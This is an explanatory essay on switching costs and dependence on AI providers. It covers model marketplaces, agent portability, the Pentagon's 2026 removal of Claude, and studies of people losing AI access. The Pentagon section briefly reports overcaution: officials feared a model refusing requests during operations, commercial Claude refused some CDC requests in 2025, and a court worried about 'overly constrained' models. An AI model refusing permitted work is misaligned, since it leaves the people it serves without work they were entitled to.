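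Microsoft added Copilot to its household plans and raised their prices. Australia's competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had told about 2.7 million customers to accept the increase or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper plan that left Copilot out. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

The main advantage of an assistant built into office software is its access to files. Copilot can search the email, meetings and documents that an employee already has permission to see. An employee who prefers Claude usually needs her IT department to approve a connection to the same files.

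But access hasn't ensured heavy use. Microsoft sells the full business version of Copilot as an extra, so its sales give some measure of demand. In January 2026 it reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3 percent of the more than 450 million seats for its business office software. People with a licence may not use Copilot much either. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave licences to 1,000 staff for three months at the end of 2024 and found that they used it on average little more than once per working day. Both figures describe early versions, and staff may use better versions more.

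### What a user grants to Dots and Muse

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can access people's data without being built into a phone. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

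Suppose a user connects her email, calendar and supermarket account to an AI agent and tells it to reorder coffee when she runs low but never to spend more than $50 without asking. To move to a competitor such as Meta's Muse, she has to grant each permission again and repeat both instructions, which might take half an hour. Finding out whether the new agent stays within the $50 limit takes longer and could cost her money. She also has to withdraw the old agent's permissions, or both agents may order coffee.

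That last problem makes multihoming harder than it is with chatbots. Someone can put the same question to ChatGPT and Claude and compare the answers, but she wouldn't want two agents replying to the same email. Connecting accounts directly also gives the companies that run them some control, since an agent that manages her Gmail needs Google's cooperation as well as her consent.

Meta can promote Muse to people who already use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is a fast start, but it equals only about 5 percent of the 205 million people who used Facebook daily in those countries at the end of 2023, when Meta last published the number. Setting up an account is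 also a much smaller commitment than letting an agent spend money, and the number of people who have let Muse spend money would be more informative.

### Availability and use

Default placement has so far helped assistants less than it helped search engines. ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without a phone or office suite of its own. Microsoft built Cortana into Windows 10 in 2015 and put it on the taskbar, then retired the app in 2023. Meta said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across its apps. Yet in Zou's American survey a year later, ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude was the main assistant for 90 percent of users, leaving about 10 percent for Meta AI, Copilot, Siri and all others combined.

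Gemini is the best evidence that promoting an assistant through existing products does help it gain users. Google has promoted it through Android and search, and it came second in that survey. But Google's models also improved greatly over the same period, and no one has separated the effects of promotion from those of better models.

Most of this evidence also comes from assistants that mainly answered questions. A built-in assistant could do little that a downloaded app couldn't, and Siri and Cortana often gave worse answers than ChatGPT. Being the default is a bigger advantage when only the built-in assistant can control other apps.

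Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from European iPhones may allow a rough test of whether a built-in assistant draws users away from rivals. If iPhone owners elsewhere use ChatGPT less after Siri AI arrives and Europeans don't, the likely reasons would be Siri AI's placement and access. The Android changes due in August 2027 could then help separate the effects of placement and access, because rivals will gain the same access as Gemini while phone makers can still keep Gemini as the default.

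## Businesses that build on AI models and agents

A business that builds AI into its own product usually rents a model through an API. Its software sends text to the provider's computers and gets the model's answer back as text. Windows programs also used APIs to reach the operating system, but those had thousands of functions, which IBM never managed to copy. A basic model API needs little more than one function, and the main providers' versions are similar, so changing supplier can mean changing a few lines of code.

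OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, makes switching models even easier. Developers connect to it once and can then use hundreds of models from different companies, for a fee of 5.5 percent on the credit they buy. A developer can move from Claude to Gemini by changing the model name in the request.

### How often businesses change models

Popular models do not stay popular for long. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's public records and data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 percent of its traffic. The same ten had about 30 percent in September and none in February, before any of them came out. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point in the year.

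But a new model often replaces an older one from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were barely affected. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, asks why demand for one company's models persists when switching seems easy. Claude 3.7 cost $3 per million tokens (the pieces of words providers use to measure text) and scored 60 percent on a coding test. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73 percent, yet developers used Claude more. They may have valued something the test missed, trusted the brand, or used coding tools that worked best with Claude. Only the last of these is a switching cost. The comparison also came within weeks of Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, when Google was still limiting its use.

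Programmers on OpenRouter largely preferred Claude until August 2025, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 and took the lead. Use of other models did not immediately fall, so new work probably made up much of Grok's traffic.

In the Azure data, the share of firms using only one model in a month fell from over 75 percent in mid-2023 to just over 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of the firms that used several still gave one model more than 90 percent of their work, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. These figures are weak evidence about provider dependence, however. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's, so a firm using three models might have had only one supplier. And a firm using a single model is not locked in if it could quickly switch to another.

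The market for *open-weight* models, which anyone may download and run, provides better evidence of inertia. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model at very different prices, yet Demirer and colleagues estimate that a seller who raised its price by 10 percent would lose only about 10 percent of its traffic. Egan and colleagues' equivalent estimate for people who subscribe to chat assistants was 46 percent. The response to open-weight prices is weak for nominally the same product, although sellers differ in speed and reliability and the estimate captures only quick reactions.

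Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. Total use of those models nearly tripled over that period, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but most of the growth in traffic went to cheaper models. OpenRouter mainly attracts start-ups and developers who want to be able to switch, so large companies with direct contracts may have switched less.

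### Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek

Taboga cites one company, Lindy, as evidence that businesses can overcome switching costs when the savings are large enough. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with about 25 employees, sells an assistant for managing email and calendars. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said it had been spending more on Anthropic's models than on payroll, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). He said Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model that cost a tenth as much.

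Škvorc, an engineer at Lindy, reports a slightly smaller move in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, with most of the traffic going to DeepSeek and costs for that traffic falling by about 90 percent. Lindy still runs Claude Sonnet when a user chooses it or a task needs it.

Škvorc writes that changing the model's name was easy and that the work was proving users would still trust the assistant. Lindy first replayed real tasks through several models and found that the same model could score differently depending on which company ran it. It then adjusted its prompts, the written instructions it gives the model, until DeepSeek scored about as well as the old setup. Next, employees and a small share of customers tried the new version, and Lindy watched for several weeks to see whether people used the assistant less. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, had passed the first tests but failed almost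 at once with real users, one of whom said the assistant seemed to have had brain surgery.

Lindy will not have to rebuild those tests the next time it switches. Much of what it spent was what Farrell and Klemperer call a learning cost, which a customer incurs only once. Crivello has said he would go back to Anthropic if it cut its prices, according to The Decoder.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that larger companies were also trying Chinese models. DoorDash was using one from Moonshot, and Airbnb and Siemens were experimenting with them. But a cheaper model's mistakes can take time to fix, and Jon Gordner, who runs the start-up Comment.io, told NPR that saving a few dollars was not worth two or three extra weeks of repairs. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are selling subscriptions cheaply to hook customers, as sellers do in Klemperer's economic model, and he plans to look at Chinese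 models if their prices rise.

AI model prices are falling for now. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, and that Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its most capable model. Lower costs may explain part of this, but the companies would have had less reason to pass the savings on if their customers couldn't easily switch.

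### Why AI companies want to sell more than models

Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that AI companies will try to create lock-in because models alone produce so little of it. They start from the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics. Suppose two companies sell equally good models and each spends $2 to process a million tokens. If one charges $3, the other can charge $2.90 and take all its customers. They keep undercutting each other until the price is $2, which leaves nothing to pay for training the models. But if switching suppliers costs a customer 10 cents per million tokens, her current supplier can charge just under $2.10 without losing her.

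Narayanan and Kapur think selling access to models comes unusually close to this case. The leading models perform similarly, and customers can compare them on hundreds of public tests. The companies have similar costs and can serve customers almost anywhere. Cheap open-weight models make it hard for the companies to keep prices high together, and routing tools remove most of the difficulty of switching.

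Thin margins are a serious problem when AI infrastructure requires so much investment. Companies may invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in it by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years with a net profit margin of 5 percent, which is more than airlines usually make, they would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP. Business software, by contrast, has kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades, partly because customers find it hard to leave.

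AI companies are therefore moving from models into products such as Claude Code and assistants that draw on a customer's documents. They also send engineers to redesign how customers work. The most ambitious step is the "digital worker", an agent that joins a team and takes on tasks like an employee. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first digital worker from a major AI company. An agent working with every team would pick up knowledge that nobody had written down, and might become, in their words, an employee "that effectively cannot be fired".

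They describe four kinds of barrier, as well as a way of charging more once customers are locked in.

| Method | How it would work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The agent accumulates memory, documents and working procedures | Most company data sits in other firms' systems, such as Salesforce |
| Ecosystem | Add-ons attract customers, who attract more add-ons | Attempts so far have failed or stayed small |
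| Commercial terms | Long contracts, prepaid credit, or AI included with other software | Buyers can demand portability, and only firms like Microsoft and Google can bundle |
| Behaviour | Staff lose old skills, learn one product's ways or grow attached to a model | Researchers understand some of these effects poorly |
| Charging for results | The provider takes a fee per solved problem or a share of savings | Results are hard to measure |

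The ecosystem barrier protected Windows, but it has been the least successful barrier in AI. OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024 to offer customised versions of ChatGPT made by users. It said users had already created more than 3 million, over forty times the number of Windows applications in 1999. But Narayanan and Kapur call the store unsuccessful and consider Claude's plugins too thin to create much of a switching cost. A likely reason is that many customised versions consist of a page of instructions and a few files, which anyone can copy into another assistant, whereas porting a Windows program took months.

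They also doubt that contracts will hold customers for long, since experienced buyers negotiate them and antitrust regulators can scrutinise them. Bundling, as with Copilot and Gemini in office software, holds customers more strongly. The behavioural barrier is probably strongest where quality is hard to judge. A firm can test whether code runs, but it may never know whether another model would have given better strategic advice, so it stays with the brand it trusts.

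Data feedback could add to these barriers. Most companies still keep their work out of AI training, but Narayanan and Kapur point out that a provider needs only one willing customer in each industry to start.

The first step in their argument may be the weakest, because customers did not treat models as interchangeable in 2025. Open-weight models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores, yet they ended the year with only a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic. The shift of 2026 fits the argument better. The argument also depends on no company's models getting far ahead of the rest, because a company with a large lead could charge high prices without locking anyone in.

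### Agents that do the work of moving

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to make many business systems easier to leave. Firms often keep an accounting or payroll system because switching takes so much work. Someone has to match the fields in the old database to those in the new one, transfer the records, reconnect other programs and run both systems until the new one works. Agents can do these jobs because they have clear measures of success, such as whether a payment went through. Catalini and colleagues argue that as agents make this labour cheap, the only strong barriers left are useful context that a customer cannot export and the refusal of other parties to move.

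The cost of checking is harder to reduce. Suppose a move requires $80,000 of routine work and $20,000 of checking by people. If agents cut the cost of the routine work by 95 percent and of the checking by a quarter, the total falls from $100,000 to $19,000, including $15,000 for checking. Catalini and colleagues make a similar point about payroll. Moving the records becomes easy, but a firm may stay with a provider that has filed its taxes correctly for years and accepts responsibility for errors. Likewise, agents can write thousands of connectors between programs, but companies will pay for connectors that someone has reviewed and will repair.

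This disagrees with Narayanan and Kapur less than it first appears to. The digital worker they describe is dangerous because it holds context that the customer can't export, but they leave open how much of an agent's knowledge will be impossible to export. An agent in an accounts department may learn that one supplier's invoices always carry the wrong tax code. If it saves this in a file the firm can read, any other agent can use it, but if the provider keeps it in a memory the firm can't copy, the firm loses it by leaving. The outcome depends on the provider's design and the customer's contract.

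### Two large rewrites

Two software projects from 2026 test whether agents can do the work of moving. Both involved changing the programming language of a large system, a job that companies used to avoid because it took so long. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner converted Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to convert Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. He finished in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

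Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others, which could not see its reasoning, looked for mistakes. The project relied on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks and work regardless of the language Bun is written in. Without them, he would have had little way of knowing whether a million new lines of code worked.

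Vaughan (2026) reports that the new code passed 99.8 percent of the tests, but that programmers then counted 13,365 "unsafe" blocks in it, sections where Rust's compiler does not enforce all its usual protections against memory errors. Avoiding such errors was the reason for choosing Rust. Sumner had planned to reduce the unsafe code gradually after the conversion. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and benefits when Claude looks capable.

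The Bun case is strong evidence that agents can do this kind of work quickly. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison (2026), concluded that programming languages used to lock projects in but increasingly do not. However, Sumner was not leaving a supplier. His team already had all of Bun's code and tests and needed no other company's cooperation, whereas a firm leaving a payroll provider gets only the data the provider lets it export.

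Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, describe a case closer to changing suppliers. They used a language model to translate Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and guided improvements with public tests of coding agents. They could do this because OpenAI publishes the agent's code.

### What moves with an agent

Suppose a retailer has an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds of up to $100. Moving the agent from Claude to GPT involves more than changing the model's name.

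| Part of the agent | What the retailer can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text | Adjust it to suit the new model |
| Tests | Old emails and the right decisions | Run them again and remove any that expect Claude's style |
| Connectors | Standard links to orders and payments | Set them up in the new system and rebuild any that are not standard |
| Permissions | The list of what the agent may do | Grant access again and get security approval |
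| Learned knowledge | Notes that the old provider lets it export | Teach the agent the rest |
| Staff habits | General skill at giving and checking work | Learn the new agent's typical mistakes |

Open standards help most with the connectors. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI systems to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. The retailer connects its order database to a small program called an MCP server. The server gives any compatible agent a list of actions, such as finding an order, with a description of each and the information it requires. The agent sends a request in the standard form, and the server returns the result. Connecting four agents to ten business systems could take 40 connectors without a standard, but with one it takes 14 pieces of software, one for each agent and one for each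 system.

With MCP, a company that writes a connector for its product reaches customers of every compatible agent, much as Netscape hoped an application written for its browser would reach users of every operating system. The largest agent provider therefore gains little from having the most connectors. Narayanan and Kapur accept that if open standards keep the layer that coordinates agents easy to replace, the profits may go to customers and the firms that install agents for them.

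The MCP standard does not make permissions portable. Taboga counts MCP among the switching costs because each installation has its own credentials and access rules. MCP also does not ensure that two models will use the same tool in the same way. If a customer sends an angry email with no order number, Claude might ask for the number where GPT would pay the refund. Unless the retailer's tests are good enough to catch this difference, it will find out only when the refunds show up in its accounts.

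Prompts and tests are mostly text, so they need no special standard, but the retailer has to keep them somewhere it controls. If its staff build everything inside the provider's product, they may have to rebuild it when the retailer leaves that provider. Staff habits are the hardest to transfer. Employees who no longer know how to handle refunds themselves will also find any interruption harder to deal with.

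Easier switching reduces dependence on a provider, but not on AI. Lindy could replace most of its use of Claude, but it would have no product without a language model. A firm that relies on agents to move its software also needs a working agent when it decides to leave its provider. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls meeting Sumner while US export controls had made Fable, the model that did much of the Bun rewrite, unavailable.

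## The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

In March 2026, the US Department of Defense gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from all their systems. Lindy chose when to leave Anthropic and kept Claude for the tasks that still needed it, but these offices had neither option. The order was a rare test of how hard it is for an institution to change AI supplier, because people had to move whether or not they liked the replacement.

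### The dispute over permitted uses

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. The Pentagon answered that no supplier could put itself in the military's chain of command by limiting lawful uses of its product, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

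On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. Two days later the department's chief information officer set a 180-day limit for removing the technology, which ended on 1 September.

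### How the Pentagon came to depend on one model

The Pentagon used *sole sourcing*, or buying from a single supplier, for AI on its classified networks, where Claude was for a time the only authorised model. It used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

Rivals could not catch up quickly, because approval is slow. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, also said that other AI companies had done less to win large customers by sending engineers to work with them.

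Contractors then built Claude into their own products. The best-known example is Maven, Palantir software that the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Air Force Times reported that Maven relied on many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. An office could therefore depend on Claude without signing a contract with Anthropic.

*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account of when the leadership noticed this dependence. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether its AI had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael went to Hegseth, and described finding the department so dependent on one software provider, with no alternative, as a "whoa moment for the whole leadership."

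He feared that the software might go down, or refuse a request, during an operation. The first fear looks weak, because the court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. A refusal is more plausible, because training affects what a model will do. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon, however, used a version made for national security work.

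Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors. But he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would make little sense if Claude were easy to replace. An anonymous senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work.

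### The parts of the cost

Most of the evidence on cost dates from March 2026, when the phase-out had just begun. It comes mainly from Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* and from Air Force Times.

| Part of the change | What people expected | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | "Simple" | Anonymous source close to Palantir |
| Recertifying systems | 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security |
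| Rewriting prompts and workflows | Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven | Anonymous source familiar with the matter |
| Retraining staff | Users would have to learn a new model's weaknesses | Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official |
| Delay by users | Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change | Anonymous Pentagon technologist |

Most of these people had a stake in the matter. Palantir had good reason to reassure its customers that it could manage without Claude. Saunders's company sells to the government, and he had helped the military adopt chatbots. Kahn had no obvious stake, but she did not estimate how long retraining would take.

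*Recertification* is the security review a system must pass again after an important part changes. A developer on OpenRouter can change models by editing a name, but on a classified network the new model must be approved first. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

Some of that work would have been necessary even if the Pentagon had kept Claude, because each new version also had to pass tests by the Pentagon and cloud companies before anyone could use it. Switching adds only the work that a new supplier requires and a new version of Claude would not, such as getting the company a security clearance. Saunders's estimate doesn't separate this added work from the testing that would have happened anyway.

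Slow approval costs an office much more when it has only one supplier. Suppose, using invented figures, that an office loses $100,000 worth of work each month it has no model, and that a replacement takes 15 months to approve and one month to install. The office loses $1.6 million if it starts the approval only after losing its supplier, but $100,000 if it already has a second model approved. If the chance of losing the supplier is one in ten, keeping a second model approved is worth paying up to $150,000.

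The phase-out period gave the Pentagon some of the protection a second supplier would have provided, because offices could keep using Claude while they prepared to replace it. The military was still using it in the war with Iran after the designation. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the Pentagon wanted another vendor. A sudden cut-off by a hostile supplier would have been more disruptive.

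Rewriting is harder to plan for, since an institution may not know everywhere it uses a model. The Pentagon had to order its contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic. Its own developers complained that they would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One official said staff were already doing some of Claude's work by hand in Excel.

Kahn worried about retraining because people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected the heaviest users to be most at risk. But she also described the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon. Removing an agent that ran part of an operation would probably be much harder.

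People delayed for several reasons. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, expecting a settlement before the deadline. That was a sensible gamble, since an office that switched early might have to pay to switch back. Others thought Claude was better. One IT contractor called it "the best" and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Counting that kind of preference as a switching cost would overstate the lock-in.

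### What happened at the deadline

Some civilian agencies cut off Claude within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. A company that used Claude to serve the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model. But blocking a tool is easier than replacing what it did. The Department of Health and Human Services was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" as it prepared to disable Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI.

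The Pentagon took longer. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, nine days after the 180-day deadline, Michael told reporters that the move was about 90 percent complete. He said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

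The change took about seven months, roughly a month longer than planned. That is fast for a government, given that Munich spent a decade moving its offices from Windows to Linux. It is also well under the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had predicted for recertification, but his estimate was for replacing a whole system, and much of the Pentagon's work may have involved changing the model inside a system it kept. Rivals also started early. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. The department's leaders badly wanted the move to succeed and could push approvals through faster than an ordinary office could.

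Michael's 90 percent figure calls for some caution, because he had led the talks with Anthropic and written the memo that justified the designation, and he didn't explain whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The remaining 10 percent could also have been the hardest to remove. His count may leave out some use of Anthropic's models. In April, news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. It is unclear whether the agency has since stopped.

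It is also hard to tell how good the replacements are. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. That seems to contradict the complaints of March, but the models had changed since then, and both accounts are anecdotes from people with something to defend. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home accomplished the same amount as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, which had no API access and did not let the official build agents. The difference therefore reflects the Pentagon's limits on how its staff can use AI more than the quality of the models.

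### The court rulings and a possible return

The Pentagon continued with the removal while courts issued conflicting rulings. Anthropic had sued in two courts because the designation rested on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported on 5 September a post on X in which Michael wrote that the company was still classified as a supply chain risk.

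The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which considered the other law, refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request.

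A win would let Anthropic compete for military work again, but it would not put Claude back on the Pentagon's systems. Offices have now rebuilt their workflows around other models, and their staff have begun to learn those models' weaknesses. The difficulty of switching, which once helped keep Claude in place, would now favor its replacements.

### Several suppliers instead of one

Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. The Pentagon now wants several companies to supply models on the same terms. That should make the next change of supplier much cheaper, though the department will have to test and approve new models from every company instead of just one.

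None of this has made the Pentagon less dependent on AI in general. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that staff must now run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

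## What happens when people lose access to AI

When the Pentagon removed Claude, its staff could switch to ChatGPT or Grok, so their difficulties came mostly from provider dependence. Technology dependence becomes apparent when people have to work without any AI. Few people have had to do that for long, and most of the evidence comes from one short ban and some small studies.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to answer customers' letters and then loses access to it. If a letter takes one minute with AI and ten by hand, going back could be hard simply because AI was faster. It could be harder still if the clerks are out of practice and now need twenty minutes. Or the insurer may have let its clerks go, so that nobody can answer the letters until it hires and trains new ones.

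If AI was better but the insurer still has its skilled clerks, losing AI puts it back where it was before. But if the clerks have lost their skill or left, the insurer is worse off than if it had never adopted AI, at least until it retrains or replaces them. Losing skills and staff can therefore entrench dependence in a way that a good product alone does not. So far there is good evidence that people find AI better, mixed evidence that existing skills fade, and very little evidence about organisations that have lost the staff or process they would need to work without AI.

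### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access on 28 April after addressing the authority's concerns. Two teams of economists used public records from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, to compare Italian software developers with those in other European countries.

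Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50 percent less likely to release software on the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, after which their release rate recovered. They suspected that people had lost time getting around the ban, since Italians' searches for tools that hide a user's location had jumped. But only about 2 percent of these developers released anything on a given day, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant fall.

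The same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 developers over the first four working days and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Perhaps ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they couldn't recognise, or had distracted them.

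In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. They tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including all four weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Ital
ians' output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered a month after the ban ended.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the conflict to the length of the studies, since software takes weeks to plan, write and test. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a 7.9 percent fall in the first week alone. The studies also used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each developer did per week. Someone who dropped from ten changes a day to seven would look unaffected by the daily measure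 and 30 percent less productive by the weekly one. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they count actions, so the difference in measures doesn't fully explain the conflict either. Kreitmeir and Raschky also classed about half of all users as less experienced and used a different set of comparison countries. The longer study is the better guide to losing ChatGPT for a month, but its weekly estimates vary a lot, and the fall almost disappears in the third week.

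The two teams also disagree about what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Claude and Google's Bard were still available. Bonabi and colleagues point out that Bard reached the European Union only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, kept working throughout. Output fell by similar amounts in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it didn't, so few developers seem to have switched to it. For people who obeyed the ban, it was therefore close to a test of losing AI chat altogether.

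However, Italy's ban on ChatGPT is weak evidence of what losing AI would do in 2026. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and every developer who used it had been working without it the previous autumn. They lost a place to ask questions and copy snippets of code. A developer who works as Jarred Sumner did on Bun, with dozens of copies of Claude writing and reviewing the code, would lose most of her output. The estimated fall of 6.4 percent could be far too low for such developers, and no later ban has provided a comparable estimate.

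### Developers who would not give up AI

The best recent evidence comes from a METR study that went wrong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found in an earlier study that experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks in early 2025 when they could use AI. It began the second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

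METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers were declining to take part in its study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

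METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it thinks this contributed to the problem. Suppose a developer values her time at $100 an hour and considers submitting the task that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. If METR forbids AI, she spends 18 extra hours, worth $1,800 to her. METR would pay her $2,700 for those hours at the old rate but only $900 at the new one. She would submit the task in the first study and withhold it in the second, even if neither her skills nor the AI had changed.

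The refusals still show that these developers valued AI highly, but not that they had lost the ability to work without it. To test that, METR would have had to compare how well they worked without AI during the study with how well they had worked before they started using it. Most of those who stayed in the study completed tasks without AI, and the typical participant had ten years of experience. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, but unwillingness would explain that just as well as inability.

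The refusals also made it harder to measure how much AI helps. Tasks now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4 percent less for new recruits, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR believes the true benefit is larger because people withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

### The protests over GPT-4o

People can also object strongly to losing one model when they still have others. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or a creative partner, and that the new model was cold. OpenAI gave in within days and let paying users choose GPT-4o again. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model for good, and it did so on 13 February despite more protests.

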